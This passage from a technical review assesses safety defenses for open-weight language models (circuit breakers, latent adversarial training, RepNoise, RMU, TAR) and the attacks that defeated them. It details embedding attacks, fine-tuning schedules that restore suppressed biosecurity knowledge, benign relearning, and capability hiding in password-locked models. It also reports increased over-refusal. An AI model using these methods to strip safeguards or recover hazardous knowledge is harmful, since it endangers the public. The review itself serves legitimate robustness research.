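| Writing the start of the model's answer | 95.0 | 4.9 | 84.9 | 3.3 |
| Steering internal activations | 73.7 | 6.2 | 91.2 | 8.7 |
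| Optimizing input embeddings | 92.1 | 15.7 | 80.4 | 9.6 |
| Average over all ten settings | 76.7 | 9.8 | 38.1 | 3.8 |

Scores on general benchmarks fell by less than 1%. The training data included none of the attacks, but the researchers used stored attack prompts from HarmBench's validation set to choose their training settings.

Zou and colleagues also applied circuit breakers to a model that reads images. Projected gradient descent, limited to changing each pixel value by at most $32/255$, made the original model comply with 91.0% of harmful requests and the defended one with 14.3%. They contrasted this result with standalone image classifiers, where robustness to such attacks remains an open problem. The comparison slightly favors circuit breakers, because a robust classifier has to label the altered picture correctly, whereas a circuit-broken model only has to avoid giving a useful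 harmful answer and can output gibberish instead.

The defense resisted unseen attacks, but it could also fail on subjects missing from its training data. When the researchers trained a model only on cybercrime examples, attacks succeeded on 4.4% of cybercrime requests but 80.1% of misinformation requests. The defense covers the kinds of harmful text its developers collected and some related kinds.

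Circuit breakers also made the model refuse more harmless requests, though measurements of the increase differ. Zou and colleagues found that Llama-3's refusals of ordinary user requests rose from 2.2% to 6.2%. *Breaking Circuit Breakers*, published by the research group Confirm Labs in July 2024, found a rise from 4% to 38.5% on harmless prompts from OR-Bench that were written to sound suspicious. In the online discussion of the post, a co-author gave the example of the defended model refusing to help a person with Covid who could barely breathe and wanted treatment "without breaking the law". A model that refuses more requests of every kind also refuses more attacks, so some of the improvement in the table may come from a stricter threshold for refusal.

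### The embedding attack, run again

The last attack in the table became the main point of dispute. A language model replaces each token with an embedding, a list of 4,096 numbers in both of these models. Someone running a downloaded model can skip that step and feed in any numbers, including ones that correspond to no token. *Soft Prompt Threats*, by Schwinn, Dobre and colleagues, developed this into an attack on open-weight models. Unlike tokens, embeddings can change by small amounts, so gradient descent works on them directly. In the circuit-breaker tests, the attacker could adjust about 80,000 numbers, with no limit on their size.

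In July 2024 Schwinn and Geisler repeated the attack with a different optimizer and starting point. The success rate rose from 15.7% to 57.2% on the defended Mistral model and from 9.6% to 51.7% on Llama-3. They then sampled several outputs for each request and counted the attack as successful if any was harmful, which raised the rate to 100% for both models, the same as for undefended models.

Schwinn and Geisler were suspicious because of a rule of thumb from image research that an attack on continuous inputs with no size limit should always succeed. By that rule, a success rate of 9.6% suggests a weak attack more than a robust model. They acknowledged that the rule need not hold for language models. A model that gave the same refusal to every possible input would score 0% even against a strong attack, and Zou and colleagues were making a similar claim, that they had removed the model's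 ability to produce harmful outputs. The low score was therefore a reason to test further, and the repeated attack showed that the model still had this ability.

Two results in the original table had already hinted that the embedding attack was too weak a test. It succeeded on only 80.4% of requests against the undefended Llama-3, so it was not at full strength even without a defense. On the defended Mistral model, PAIR succeeded more often than the embedding attack (23.3% against 15.7%), although PAIR works only through text and uses no gradients. Before rerouting, the embedding attack had done much better than PAIR. Athalye and colleagues listed this kind of reversal among the warning signs of masked gradients, but it is only a clue here, since PAIR can rewrite the whole prompt and the embedding attack could only add a short stretch to it.

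The attack's objective may have been part of the problem. The attack searched for inputs that made the model begin its answer by agreeing, and stopped early once it found them. That usually works against an ordinary model, which tends to continue once it has agreed. But circuit breakers are designed to act later, when the harmful content begins, so the attack could reach its target and still get nothing useful. Tramèr and colleagues found the same mismatch between loss and goal in several image evaluations. *Breaking Circuit Breakers* also reports a "moderate vulnerability" to changing the attack's target text. A critic in the discussion objected that this experiment tuned and tested the target on the same single request. The reply was that finding a target that worked took only four tries.

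The figure of 100% needs more care than the two before it. Suppose a classifier wrongly marks a harmless output as harmful with probability $f$. With twenty outputs per request and independent errors, the chance of at least one false alarm is

$$1 - (1-f)^{20}$$

which is 18% if $f$ is 1% and 64% if $f$ is 5%. At 5%, false alarms alone would lift a true success rate of 57% to a reported 85%. Circuit-broken outputs may be especially easy to misjudge, because they can start out compliant and then fall apart. But errors alone are unlikely to explain a perfect score. For 200 requests, the classifier would have to be wrong about roughly one harmless output in four. Sampling also brings in real successes, since an answer that comes out harmful half the time will almost certainly do so at least once in twenty tries.

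Someone with a private copy of the model can easily generate twenty answers, so best-of-twenty is a fair test of the attack. The extra answers help less if the attacker cannot tell correct instructions from wrong ones. Undefended models also scored 100%, so the comparison does not measure how much harder circuit breakers made the attack. The single-output figures suggest they had some effect. If the stronger attack does at least as well on undefended models as the original one did, rerouting still cut its success by more than a third.

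Zou and colleagues kept the 15.7% and 9.6% figures in the version of their paper published at NeurIPS later in 2024, which does not cite the re-evaluation. In it, they call optimizing embeddings "an unrealistically strong threat model for LLMs". That is reasonable for a model behind a company's interface, where customers can send only text, but not for an open-weight model. They also present their embedding and activation attacks as stand-ins for worst-case assumptions about the attacker, so those attacks have to be about as strong as an attacker can make them.

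### Training against an attacker inside the model

Representation rerouting has no attacker in its training loop. Latent adversarial training, its closest relative, does. Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*, adapted the image recipe of Madry and colleagues by letting the attacker alter a model's internal activations instead of its input. If $h$ stands for the activations on a harmful request, each update first finds the alteration $\delta$ that makes a harmful answer most likely, within a size limit $\varepsilon$, and then trains the weights $\theta$ to refuse anyway:

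$$\delta^* = \arg\min_{\|\delta\|_2 \le \varepsilon} \ell_{\text{comply}}(h + \delta;\, \theta), \qquad \min_\theta\ \ell_{\text{refuse}}(h + \delta^*;\, \theta)$$

Projected gradient descent approximately solves the first part at four layers spread through the network, each with its own limit. A second term keeps the model's behavior on ordinary conversations close to the original.

Researchers attack activations during training because training against one kind of prompt generalizes poorly. An earlier defense called R2D2 generated fresh GCG attacks during training. In Zou and colleagues' tests, GCG succeeded against it only 7.8% of the time, but PAIR succeeded 59.9% of the time. All prompts act through the activations, so training against attacks on them might protect against many kinds of prompt at once. These attacks also take much less compute than searching over tokens. On Llama-2,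 Sheshadri and colleagues matched or beat R2D2 on all but one measure with over 700 times fewer passes through the network.

Their full method also attacks the input embeddings during training. On Llama-3, it reduced the success rate of GCG from 19.7% to 0.9%, of PAIR from 8.9% to 3.3%, and of attacks that write the start of the model's answer from 48.8% to 6.8%. Accuracy on MMLU, a general knowledge test, fell from 63.8% to 61.3%. The researchers still found handwritten prompts that got past the defended model.

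These tests all attacked the model through text, so they do not measure how it holds up against someone who alters activations directly, by more than $\varepsilon$ or with a better search. They also show that automated judges can overcount successful attacks. After reading outputs, Sheshadri and colleagues estimated that, in some cases, most of the attacks their grader marked as successful had failed, which made their defense look worse than it was. When the true success rate is a few percent, most reported successes can be false positives even if the judge is rarely wrong.

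### Later tests

The re-evaluation relied on inputs that only someone with the weights can supply, but *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) showed that ordinary text can also defeat circuit breakers. The paper tested twelve defenses against jailbreaks and prompt injection (hidden instructions in material that a model reads while doing a task), and its attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them. Three of the twelve, including circuit breakers and MetaSecAlign, work by training the model. Against circuit breakers, the attacks succeeded 100% of the time on HarmBench. MetaSecAlign had reported a 2% attack success rate on a fixed set of injection attacks, but the paper's attacks succeeded 96% of the time.

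Nasr and colleagues attacked circuit breakers with reinforcement learning. A second language model proposes prompts, receives a score for how the target responds, and updates its own weights to propose better ones. The search doesn't use the defended model's gradients, so flat or misleading gradients cannot stop it. GCG, which does use those gradients, had succeeded 11.2% and 2.5% of the time in the original tests. The reinforcement learning attack succeeded more often than GCG, as PAIR had, but by a much larger margin, although it and GCG also differed in effort. Nasr and colleagues checked all their successful attacks by hand, so judge error is a less likely explanation than it was for best-of-twenty sampling.

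Their evidence that circuit breakers failed is stronger than their explanation of why. They group the method with defenses that train on a fixed collection of attacks and then fail on new ones, but representation rerouting trains on harmful content, and its main selling point was that it avoided such collections. They make an exception for adversarial training that optimizes new attacks during training, but only for the kinds of attack it optimizes. Latent adversarial training fits that description, but it was not among the twelve defenses.

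They also gave themselves large amounts of computation, because they consider a defense insecure if a cluster of GPUs can break it in a day. Their 100% success rate therefore shows that working prompts exist for every request they tried, but not how much computation it takes to find them. A person with the weights may tamper with them instead of searching for prompts. Hossain and colleagues' tampering benchmark includes a circuit-breaker model, which failed along with the rest.

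*Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities* (2026) uses password-locked models, which researchers train to answer questions badly unless the prompt contains a password. They can then use the password to check whether an ability is still present when other methods fail to recover it. On a plain locked model, a fixed edit to the activations recovered 99% of the missing performance. After the researchers added representation rerouting, the same edit recovered −11%, meaning the model did slightly worse than without the edit, and no other method they tried, including fine-tuning, recovered more than 19%. With the password, accuracy was still within 0.04 of the unlocked level.

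So rerouting left the ability almost intact but hid it from several standard searches. The paper attributes this to the rerouting happening again each time the model runs, which lets later layers undo any fixed edit made at an earlier layer. Removing the LoRA add-on restored the plain lock. The experiment covered only four training runs on multiple-choice questions, where a model can pick the right letter even if rerouting would garble a full written answer. The paper also limits its claim to the interventions it tried and notes, citing Schwinn and Geisler, that embedding attacks tailored to each input can still break circuit breakers.

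## Representation noising

Circuit breakers made a model's harmful answers incoherent but left the ability to write them in the weights. In *Representation Noising*, Rosati, Wehner and colleagues (2024) tried to remove that ability. Their method, RepNoise, trains a model until harmful text produces activations that look like random noise at every layer, so that an attacker who later fine-tunes the model has no useful information about harmful text to start from.

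The threat model covers only tampering by fine-tuning. Rosati and colleagues count a defense as viable if a successful attack takes more training steps than the attacker can run, and if the model keeps its general abilities and can still learn harmless tasks.

### The three parts of the loss

Each training example pairs a harmful question with two answers, one harmful and one safe. The loss has three terms:

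$$L = L_{\text{safe}} + \alpha\,\frac{1}{N}\sum_{l=1}^{N} D\big(Z_l,\ \mathcal{N}(0,I)\big) - \beta\,\log\Big(\frac{1}{N}\sum_{l=1}^{N} L^{(l)}_{\text{harmful}}\Big)$$

$L_{\text{safe}}$ is the ordinary language-model loss on the safe answers. Keeping it low preserves the model's normal behavior.

In the noise term, $Z_l$ is a batch of activations that harmful answers produce at layer $l$ of $N$. $D$ measures how much that batch differs from random draws from a bell curve, so lowering $D$ makes the activations more like noise.

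The last term has a minus sign, so training raises the loss on harmful answers. Rosati and colleagues apply the model's output step to the activations at each layer to get a next-word prediction from each one, and they make all of these predictions worse. The logarithm stops this term from dominating the others as the loss grows. The coefficients $\alpha$ and $\beta$ set the balance among the terms. The noise and ascent terms exclude the question, because the model has to understand a harmful request to refuse it.

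The noise term measures only whether a batch of activations looks random as a group. Truly random activations would carry no information about the text, but a network computes the same activations every time it processes the same text. Each text could therefore still have its own distinct pattern, just as an encrypted file looks like noise but keeps its contents. Further training might then teach the model to use those patterns again.

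### The original results

Rosati and colleagues applied RepNoise to Llama-2-7B-Chat using BeaverTails, a large collection of harmful questions and answers. They then fine-tuned both the defended and undefended models on up to 10,000 harmful examples at three learning rates, and used a classifier to score the models' answers for harmfulness from 0 to 1. The undefended model's score rose from 0.05 to between 0.47 and 0.74, while the RepNoise model ended between 0.08 and 0.13. In *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, Qi, Wei and colleagues (2025) describe the RepNoise model as refusing over 90% of the test questions, although an average classifier score is not quite a refusal rate.

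Extra refusal training gave no protection, with scores of about 0.75 after every attack. RepNoise barely changed the model's scores on general benchmarks, and the model still learned harmless tasks as well as before. But it became more cautious on safe questions that sound dangerous, where full compliance fell from 88% to 71%, mostly because the model gave more partial refusals.

All three terms were necessary. With the noise term but no ascent term, the model was easier to corrupt than an undefended one. The weakest attack brought its score to 0.77, compared with 0.47 for the undefended model.

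Rosati and colleagues reported several failures. Fine-tuning at nearly four times the highest learning rate in their main tests raised the score to 0.74, as did an attack with only 100 examples from a different set of harmful questions. The results also depended heavily on the random seed, the number that fixes a program's random choices. Against the strongest attack in the main tests, the seed they had used gave a score of 0.11, but two others gave 0.75 and 0.77. They wrote that RepNoise should not yet count as a comprehensive defense.

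Their evidence that RepNoise removes information is also weakest for the version that best resisted attack. They trained a simple classifier, called a probe, to tell harmful from harmless text using only the model's activations. On an early version with $\beta = 4$, the probe did significantly worse than on the original model, but a model with that setting scored 0.65 under the strongest main attack. The setting they went on to use scored 0.12, but the probe's average accuracy fell by only 0.003, which could be chance. The probe measures whether a model can recognize harmful text, so it could have missed a loss of the ability to write it. Still, the result gives little reason to think that removing information is what protected the model.

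### The same attack with shuffled data

Qi and colleagues tested the released RepNoise model with the original code, data and settings. The code fed the attacker's examples to the model in a fixed order and always chose the model's most likely next word, so every run gave the same result. They turned on shuffling and ran each attack five times. At two of the three learning rates, the worst run produced a model almost as harmful as the undefended model after the same attack. With shuffling off, they reproduced the original scores, so the reported numbers were accurate for that order.

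An attacker can rerun the attack and keep the best result. A run on 10,000 examples took 26 minutes on Rosati and colleagues' hardware, so needing four more runs would deter few attackers. The randomness in training helped the attacker in these tests, although Rosati and colleagues had left it out of their theoretical argument for RepNoise on the grounds that including it would only make a successful attack less likely.

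Qi and colleagues also replaced the custom training program with a widely used one from Hugging Face. The attack then became more consistent and about as effective as it was against the undefended model. One likely reason is that the original program computed the loss on all of each example, including the question and the blank padding that makes examples equal in length, so some of the attack's training went into predicting blanks. The Hugging Face program computed the loss only on the answers, but the two programs also differed in other ways, and the paper does not isolate which difference mattered.

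Another flaw in the original test was that about three quarters of its questions also appeared in the data used to train both the defense and the attack. This overlap could have favored either side. When Qi and colleagues repeated the experiment with separate training and test sets, the defended and undefended models again did about equally badly.

RepNoise was therefore not robust even at the attack budget its developers had chosen. It is also a marginal case of masking, because the usual gradient search succeeded when run with a standard program. Much of the apparent resistance came from a weak implementation of the attack, as with several of the thirteen image defenses that Tramèr and colleagues broke.

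### A hundred harmless examples

Qi and colleagues found stronger evidence against the claim of removal when they fine-tuned the RepNoise model on 100 benign examples and much of its harmful behavior came back. They used two such sets. One trained the model to act as an absolutely obedient assistant, using only innocent requests. The other contained ordinary instructions, selected with a method for finding harmless data that weakens safety training.

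They argue that if a model has really lost the information needed for a task, training on data without that information should not restore its ability to do the task. They found the same kind of recovery in a second defense, Tampering Attack Resistance (TAR), and advise caution about calling either method "unlearning". *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, still uses stronger language, saying that RepNoise "dismantles the representational foundation" on which harmful changes rely, though it also notes several limitations.

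Rosati and colleagues had run similar tests and concluded that RepNoise withstood them. On a five-point harmfulness scale, obedience training took the undefended model from 1.02 to 4.2 and a RepNoise model from 1.03 to 3.4, which shows some protection but is still far from safe. After training on a large set of ordinary instructions, the RepNoise model did slightly worse than the undefended one, at 2.13 against 1.68. These tests used different RepNoise settings from the released model, so the two papers' results are not directly comparable.

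A harmful answer requires both knowledge and compliance, and the benign examples may have restored only compliance. This is especially plausible for the model trained on the obedience set, because its test prompts also told it to obey. But the examples taught nothing about harmful subjects, so any real knowledge in the answers must already have been in the model, contrary to the claim that RepNoise removed it.

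The more serious limitation is that the harmfulness score measures how compliant an answer is, not whether it is correct. BeaverTails includes questions such as how to pick a pocket, which a model can answer from common sense, though badly. The test is good evidence that RepNoise left harmful behavior easy to restore, but much weaker evidence about specialized knowledge, such as how to make a pathogen more dangerous, which is what developers most want to remove from an open model.

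### Testing knowledge separately

Łucki, Wei and colleagues (2024) came closer to measuring knowledge in *An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety*. They used multiple-choice questions on hazardous biology from the WMDP benchmark and counted the most probable of the four options as the model's answer, so a model couldn't avoid the test by refusing. They compared two unlearning methods with ordinary refusal training. Representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU), which is related to RepNoise, pushes activations on hazardous text towards random noise. Negative preference optimization (NPO) lowers the probability of the hazardous answers. The original model scored 64.4%, and guessing would score 25%.

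| Safeguard | Before any attack | After fine-tuning on 10 benign examples | After erasing directions in the activations | With an optimized prefix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RMU | 29.9% | 61.6% | 64.7% | 53.9% |
| NPO | 29.5% | 52.7% | 45.1% | 46.0% |
| Refusal training | 27.9% | 57.0% | 50.7% | 49.0% |

The benign examples came from material that the unlearning methods were supposed to preserve, and they did not overlap with the hazardous material. Training on ten of them restored 92% of the accuracy that RMU had removed. Erasing directions in the activations restored all of it without any training, so the attacker could not have taught the model anything. At least for RMU, the knowledge these questions test had stayed in the weights.

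The row for refusal training shows why a low score before an attack proves little. That model scored closest to guessing, although nobody had tried to delete anything from it. Training it to prefer refusals over correct answers had made the correct options less likely, even in a test that didn't let it refuse. A low score can therefore mean that a model has lost the knowledge or that it no longer uses it. But if a model scores high after ten unrelated examples, that is hard to explain unless the knowledge was still there.

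RMU had also appeared to resist GCG, the gradient-guided search for adversarial text. Łucki and colleagues explain that the noise RMU adds to the activations interferes with the standard attack. After they adjusted the attack's loss and placed the adversarial text before the question, accuracy rose to 53.9%. This resembles what happened with image defenses. RMU also resisted attempts to read the answers out of its intermediate activations, so a failed probe would not have shown that the knowledge was gone either. However, the prefixes that recovered the most knowledge did not always make the model produce coherent conversation.

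NPO held up better, and Łucki and colleagues see "signs of deep unlearning" in it. It also damaged general knowledge more than RMU did, reducing MMLU accuracy from 58.1% to 52.1%. With 1,000 benign examples instead of ten, all three models fully recovered. NPO's slower recovery is consistent with it having removed some of the knowledge or having hidden it in a way that takes longer to undo.

### What makes forgotten material return

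In *Unlearning or Obfuscating?*, Hu, Fu and colleagues (2024) use "benign relearning" to mean fine-tuning that restores supposedly forgotten material with data that doesn't contain it. They fine-tuned unlearned models on general biology text from public articles, after checking that the text didn't answer any of the test questions. One model's answer quality rose from 1.27 to 6.2 on a ten-point scale.

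Even if the knowledge really had gone, the model could have worked out the answers from the related biology it had just been trained on. A second experiment by Hu and colleagues is harder to explain that way. They trained Llama-2 to memorize lists of common first names in which "Anthony" and "Mark" appeared together, then made it unlearn the lists until it never produced the pair. Next they fine-tuned it on the same lists, cut off at "Anthony". When the original lists had contained the pair seven times, the model produced "Mark" after "Anthony" in every test, although "Mark" was not in the fine-tuning data and could not be deduced from "Anthony". When the pair had appeared only once, the model never produced it. Their explanation is that unlearning makes each word less likely but leaves the associations between words, so restoring one word can restore the next.

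Relearning did not always work. Deeper unlearning made keywords harder to recover, and longer fine-tuning sometimes recovered fewer of them. After RMU, multiple-choice answers were easy to recover, but Hu and colleagues could not get the model to complete sentences effectively. The form of the question can therefore affect whether an evaluator concludes that knowledge has survived.

The form of the fine-tuning data also matters. In an earlier benchmark, relearning worked best with text on the same topic as the forgotten material. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (Yoon, Hong and colleagues, 2026) found that the benchmark had used different numbers of training steps for the different sets of text. With equal step limits, most of the advantage of same-topic text disappeared, and in a test about Harry Potter, even meaningless Latin filler worked about as well as text about Harry Potter.

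They then made a model forget the names of ten invented authors. Fine-tuning on other facts about those authors recovered fewer of the names than fine-tuning on questions that asked for different authors' names in the same wording. In one case, the other facts recovered no names even after many steps, while the questions about different authors recovered names in only a few. Because the authors were invented, the model can't have inferred their names, so unlearning seems to have at least partly suppressed a way of answering while the names stayed in the weights.

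This makes a failure to relearn hard to interpret. An evaluator who tried only the facts about the same authors could have concluded that the names were gone. Similarly, in the password-locked models in the previous section, rerouting hid an ability from fine-tuning, but the password could still unlock it.

Yoon and colleagues also tried rewriting the material in many forms before making the model forget it. This suppressed benign relearning and did less harm to the model's other abilities. The rewriting may have made the removal more thorough, or the benign data may no longer have matched what the training had suppressed. Erasing directions in the activations, as Łucki and colleagues did with RMU, could help show which explanation is right, because it needs no relearning data.

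## Tampering Attack Resistance (TAR)

*Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues, 2024) introduced Tampering Attack Resistance (TAR), which trains a model against fine-tuning attacks. RepNoise was also meant to withstand fine-tuning, but its training included no such attacks. TAR repeatedly fine-tunes a copy of the model on hazardous text, checks whether the safeguard still works, and changes the original weights so that the safeguard holds up better next time. This applies the idea behind adversarial training for images to an attacker who changes weights instead of pixels.

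The main aim of TAR was to keep a model from supplying knowledge useful for building weapons. The test was the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP) benchmark, which has 1,273 multiple-choice questions on biosecurity, 408 on chemical security and 1,987 on cybersecurity. The questions cover expert knowledge that is related to hazardous knowledge but not itself hazardous, so a high score is only an indirect sign of danger. The undefended model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, answers 70.5% of the biosecurity questions correctly. A successful defense keeps the score near the 25% expected from guessing, even after an attack.

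### The initial safeguard

TAR starts with a step called Random Mapping, which resembles RepNoise and RMU. A fixed rule assigns every token its own random list of numbers, $r$. Whenever the token appears in hazardous text, training turns the model's activation $h$ for that token towards $r$, at every layer:

$$L_{\text{map}} = 1 - \frac{|h \cdot r|}{\|h\|\,\|r\|}$$

The loss is zero when $h$ and $r$ lie along the same line. A second term, the ordinary language-model loss on harmless text, preserves the model's other abilities.

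If the mapping worked perfectly, each activation would identify only its own token and carry no information about the surrounding text, so the model could not interpret the text. Random Mapping alone reduced biosecurity accuracy to 27.3%, but fine-tuning attacks then raised it to 61.6% on average. TAR's second stage is meant to prevent that recovery.

### Simulating attacks during training

The second stage uses meta-learning, which trains a model to respond in a particular way to further training. Researchers usually use meta-learning to find weights from which a model learns new tasks quickly, but TAR uses it to find weights from which the model learns hazardous material poorly.

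An inner loop plays the attacker. It copies the current weights $\theta$ and fine-tunes the copy for 64 steps. In simplified form, with $\eta_a$ as the attacker's learning rate:

$$\theta_0 = \theta, \qquad \theta_{k+1} = \theta_k - \eta_a \nabla L_{\text{attack}}(\theta_k)$$

For biosecurity, there were six simulated attackers, one for each combination of three choices of training text and two learning rates. One choice of text began with harmless material and switched to hazardous material partway through.

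At intervals along the attack, the program computes a tamper-resistance loss $L_{\text{TR}}$ on hazardous text that the simulated attacker has not trained on. The outer loop averages the gradients of this loss over the sampled points, adds the gradient of a retain loss, and updates the original weights:

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta\Big(\lambda_{\text{TR}}\, \overline{\nabla L_{\text{TR}}(\theta_k)} + \lambda_{\text{retain}}\, \nabla L_{\text{retain}}(\theta)\Big)$$

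The bar stands for the average, and the two $\lambda$ values set the balance between resistance and ordinary ability. The retain loss combines the language-model loss on harmless text with the squared distance between the model's activations and those it had before this stage. The program then discards the attacked copy and starts again, for a total of 750 rounds and 48,000 simulated attack steps, many times more than a real attacker would need.

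The outer update assumes that a small change in the starting weights changes the weights at the end of the attack by the same amount. This approximation avoids differentiating through every step of the attack, as an exact calculation would require, but it can be far off. In the one-weight model with a step size of 0.5, each step halves the distance to the target, so moving the start by 1 moves the weight after three steps by only 0.125. The substitute backward pass used against image defenses is a similar approximation, but there the attacker can check the final picture. A developer can check TAR only by running attacks, and no set of attacks covers every possibility.

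Tamirisa and colleagues found that the choice of tamper-resistance loss mattered a great deal. An earlier method by Henderson and colleagues had simply tried to make the attacker's loss as high as possible. When Tamirisa's group tried this, the model learned to make the attacker's loss explode in the first few steps, while the loss at later steps stayed low. They switched to maximizing entropy, which measures how evenly the model spreads its probability over possible next tokens. Llama-3 has 128,256 tokens, so the highest possible entropy is

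$$\ln(128{,}256) \approx 11.76$$

At that value every token is equally likely, so the model's predictions are useless. By the end of training with this loss, the simulated attacker made no useful progress at any of its 64 steps.

### The reported results

"Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs" (2024) tested TAR against 28 fine-tuning attacks. The attacks varied in training text, optimizer, learning rate, batch size, and whether they updated all the weights or only a LoRA add-on. Most ran for 1,000 steps and two ran for 5,000. After the attacks, accuracy on biosecurity questions averaged 31.3% with TAR, compared with 57% to 60% with four other methods. According to the abstract, attackers could not remove the safeguard "even after thousands of steps of fine-tuning".

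Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2025) published a revised version under the same title at ICLR. In the abstract, they claim resistance to hundreds of fine-tuning steps, down from thousands in the earlier version. They tested 26 attacks of 500 steps each, after which the model's accuracy averaged 35.2% on biosecurity questions, 27.1% on chemical security and 28.6% on cybersecurity. The last two scores are close to guessing, but the undefended model scores only 47.8% and 46.4% on those questions.

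The biosecurity average hides a wide spread, which shows up when the 26 attackers are grouped by what they varied:

| What the attackers varied | Attackers | Accuracy after attack |
|---|---|---|
| Training text, with otherwise standard settings | 8 | 24–30% |
| Batch size | 4 | 24–28% |
| Optimizer (two alternatives) | 4 | 24–28% |
| Optimizer (Adadelta) | 2 | 43–44% |
| Short warm-up at the usual learning rates | 2 | 25% |
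| Learning rate that repeatedly falls and restarts | 2 | 52–53% |
| Much lower learning rate | 2 | 60–61% |
| LoRA add-on instead of all the weights | 2 | 62–68% |

Eight of the 26 attackers got above 40% accuracy, and the best came within three points of the undefended model, so Tamirisa and colleagues are too generous when they write that accuracy stayed near random chance for nearly all attacks. They had already acknowledged in the 2024 version that TAR was not robust to LoRA. This is a large gap in the defense, since many people fine-tune with LoRA anyway.

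Qi and colleagues object to averaging over attackers. Of the original 28 attackers, 20 used the same fine-tuning approach on the same text with different settings, and only two used LoRA, so the most effective attack had little influence on the headline figure, even though a real attacker would choose it. Averaging over repeated runs creates a similar problem. Each figure in the table is the mean of three runs, so two failures at 25% and one success at 60% would appear as 37%, even though the attacker could keep the successful model. Hossain and colleagues say the whole field has a crisis of reproducible and realistic evaluation, with papers using different attacks, threat models and metrics.

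Tamirisa's group also applied TAR to refusals, with weaker results. After fine-tuning attacks, jailbreaks succeeded 63.9% of the time on average, compared with 72.5% for ordinary Llama-3. Before any fine-tuning, the TAR model was easier to jailbreak than ordinary Llama-3 (31.4% compared with 14.7%).

### The same attacks with new seeds

Qi and colleagues repeated three of the original 1,000-step attacks on the released biosecurity model, using the original code and five random seeds for each. The 2024 paper had reported that two of these attacks failed completely and that the third raised accuracy to about 45%. Those figures fell within the range of the new runs. But for all three attacks, the most successful run restored accuracy to more than 60%, close to the original model's level.

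The cause was partly a software fault. The data-loading library had replaced the researchers' random seeds with a default one. Tamirisa and colleagues confirmed this and found that their test attackers had received the training examples only in orders that TAR had already trained against. After they fixed the problem, resistance held for 500 steps whatever the order of the data but became unpredictable after that, and the conference version's tests stop at 500 steps.

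The prompt format also mattered. The standard WMDP test gives the model a bare question and compares the probabilities of the letters A to D. The first released TAR model scored about 25% on this test. Its score rose above 45% when Qi and colleagues put the same questions in Llama-3's usual chat format and had people or GPT-4o read the chosen answer from the model's full reply. The model could therefore still use much of the knowledge that TAR was supposed to restrict, without any change to its weights.

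Tamirisa and colleagues traced this flaw to their training data. The supposedly harmless text used to preserve the model's abilities contained a significant amount of the material they wanted to suppress, so the two parts of the loss worked against each other. They cleaned the data and trained a new model with the same settings. Qi and colleagues confirmed that the new model stayed near 25% in either format. The runs with five seeds had used this model, so cleaning the data did not fix its weakness to fine-tuning.

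The corrected model was also worse at harmless biology. Asked "What is microbiology?", it produced strings of unrelated word fragments. TAR had trained it to produce noise rather than refusals on hazardous biology, and the noise had spread to ordinary questions. Qi and colleagues scored the fluency of answers to 100 basic biology questions by how poorly another language model, GPT-2, predicted the text, so a higher score means less fluent text. The original model scored 3.8, the first TAR model 5.0 and the corrected one 16.4.

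The corrected model also got worse at other tasks. Accuracy fell from 74.4% to 4.8% on grade-school math problems and from 54.7% to 21.1% on programming problems. The 2024 and 2025 papers missed much of this damage because they measured general ability mainly with multiple-choice questions, where the loss was about 12 points. The corrected model also complied more often with other kinds of harmful requests, with the rate on one benchmark rising from 4.3% to 18.8%. Training it to suppress biology had apparently removed some of its ordinary refusals.

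### Recovery from text TAR was meant to preserve

Another attack by Qi and colleagues used only text from the retain set, which covers knowledge TAR was supposed to preserve, and also restored most of the lost biosecurity accuracy. They conclude, as they did for RepNoise, that the biosecurity knowledge had stayed in the model.

In this test, the model might have worked out some answers from the retain text, as in Hu and colleagues' test with biology articles. The retain text came from a biology collection from which another language model had removed the passages on cell biology, so it was still close to the forbidden subject. But fine-tuning on this text could also restore accuracy on the chemical and cybersecurity questions, which had fallen as a side effect. Biology text is very unlikely to have taught the model cybersecurity, so at least that knowledge must have remained in the model.

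In Tamirisa's own tests, fine-tuning on retain text had failed completely, leaving accuracy at 24%. The attack that worked ran longer and, more importantly, changed the learning rate gradually.

### What goes wrong in the first steps

Qi and colleagues designed the gradual attack after plotting the attacker's loss in the earlier attacks. The loss had jumped in the first few steps, when the gradients were extremely large. The gradual attack therefore starts with very small steps, increases their size slowly, and reduces it towards the end. The jump largely disappeared, the loss fell smoothly towards zero, and the attack restored most of the biosecurity accuracy in every run. It needed about as much computation as the attacks that had failed.

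The explanation that connects these measurements is an inference. In the main text, Qi and colleagues "suspect" that the large gradients cause large changes to the weights, which break the model. In an appendix, they are more definite and call the explosion "the key reason" that TAR hinders fine-tuning.

Two results from Tamirisa and colleagues support the idea that failed attacks break the model. They report that when hazardous knowledge stays low after an attack, general knowledge is low too. They also trained a version of TAR without Random Mapping, which scored 47.3% on the biosecurity questions before any attack and averaged 35.5% after the attacks. Most of those attacks trained the model on biology text, so the drop is hard to explain unless fine-tuning had damaged the model.

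The role of the large gradients is less certain. These attacks used AdamW, an optimizer that divides each weight's update by the recent size of its gradients, so a gradient 1,000 times larger does not make the step 1,000 times longer. The first gradient is computed before the attacker changes any weights, so a lower learning rate at the start affects only the length of the steps that follow. A more likely explanation is that the loss curves sharply around the released weights. A step of normal length would then land somewhere much worse, where the gradients are huge. The same thing happened in the one-weight model when the developer published $u$ instead of $w$, and a smaller step fixed it there too. Qi's group measured gradients but not curvature, so this explanation is still a guess.

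The table of attackers mostly fits this explanation. Lowering the learning rate restored about 60% accuracy within 500 steps, and a learning rate that repeatedly tapered off restored more than 50%. A short warm-up at the usual rates did not help, so the start has to be gentle enough. LoRA is harder to explain this way. It changes which parameters the attacker trains, and neither Tamirisa's group nor Qi's has isolated the reason it works so well.

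The diagnosis is awkward for Tamirisa and colleagues, who had tried to avoid this failure when designing TAR. They had rejected Henderson and colleagues' loss because it disrupted only the first few steps of an attack. They also interpret the high loss during attacks differently. In one long attack, entropy stayed near its maximum for about 200 steps, which is what they had trained for, and they take this as clear evidence that the method works as intended.

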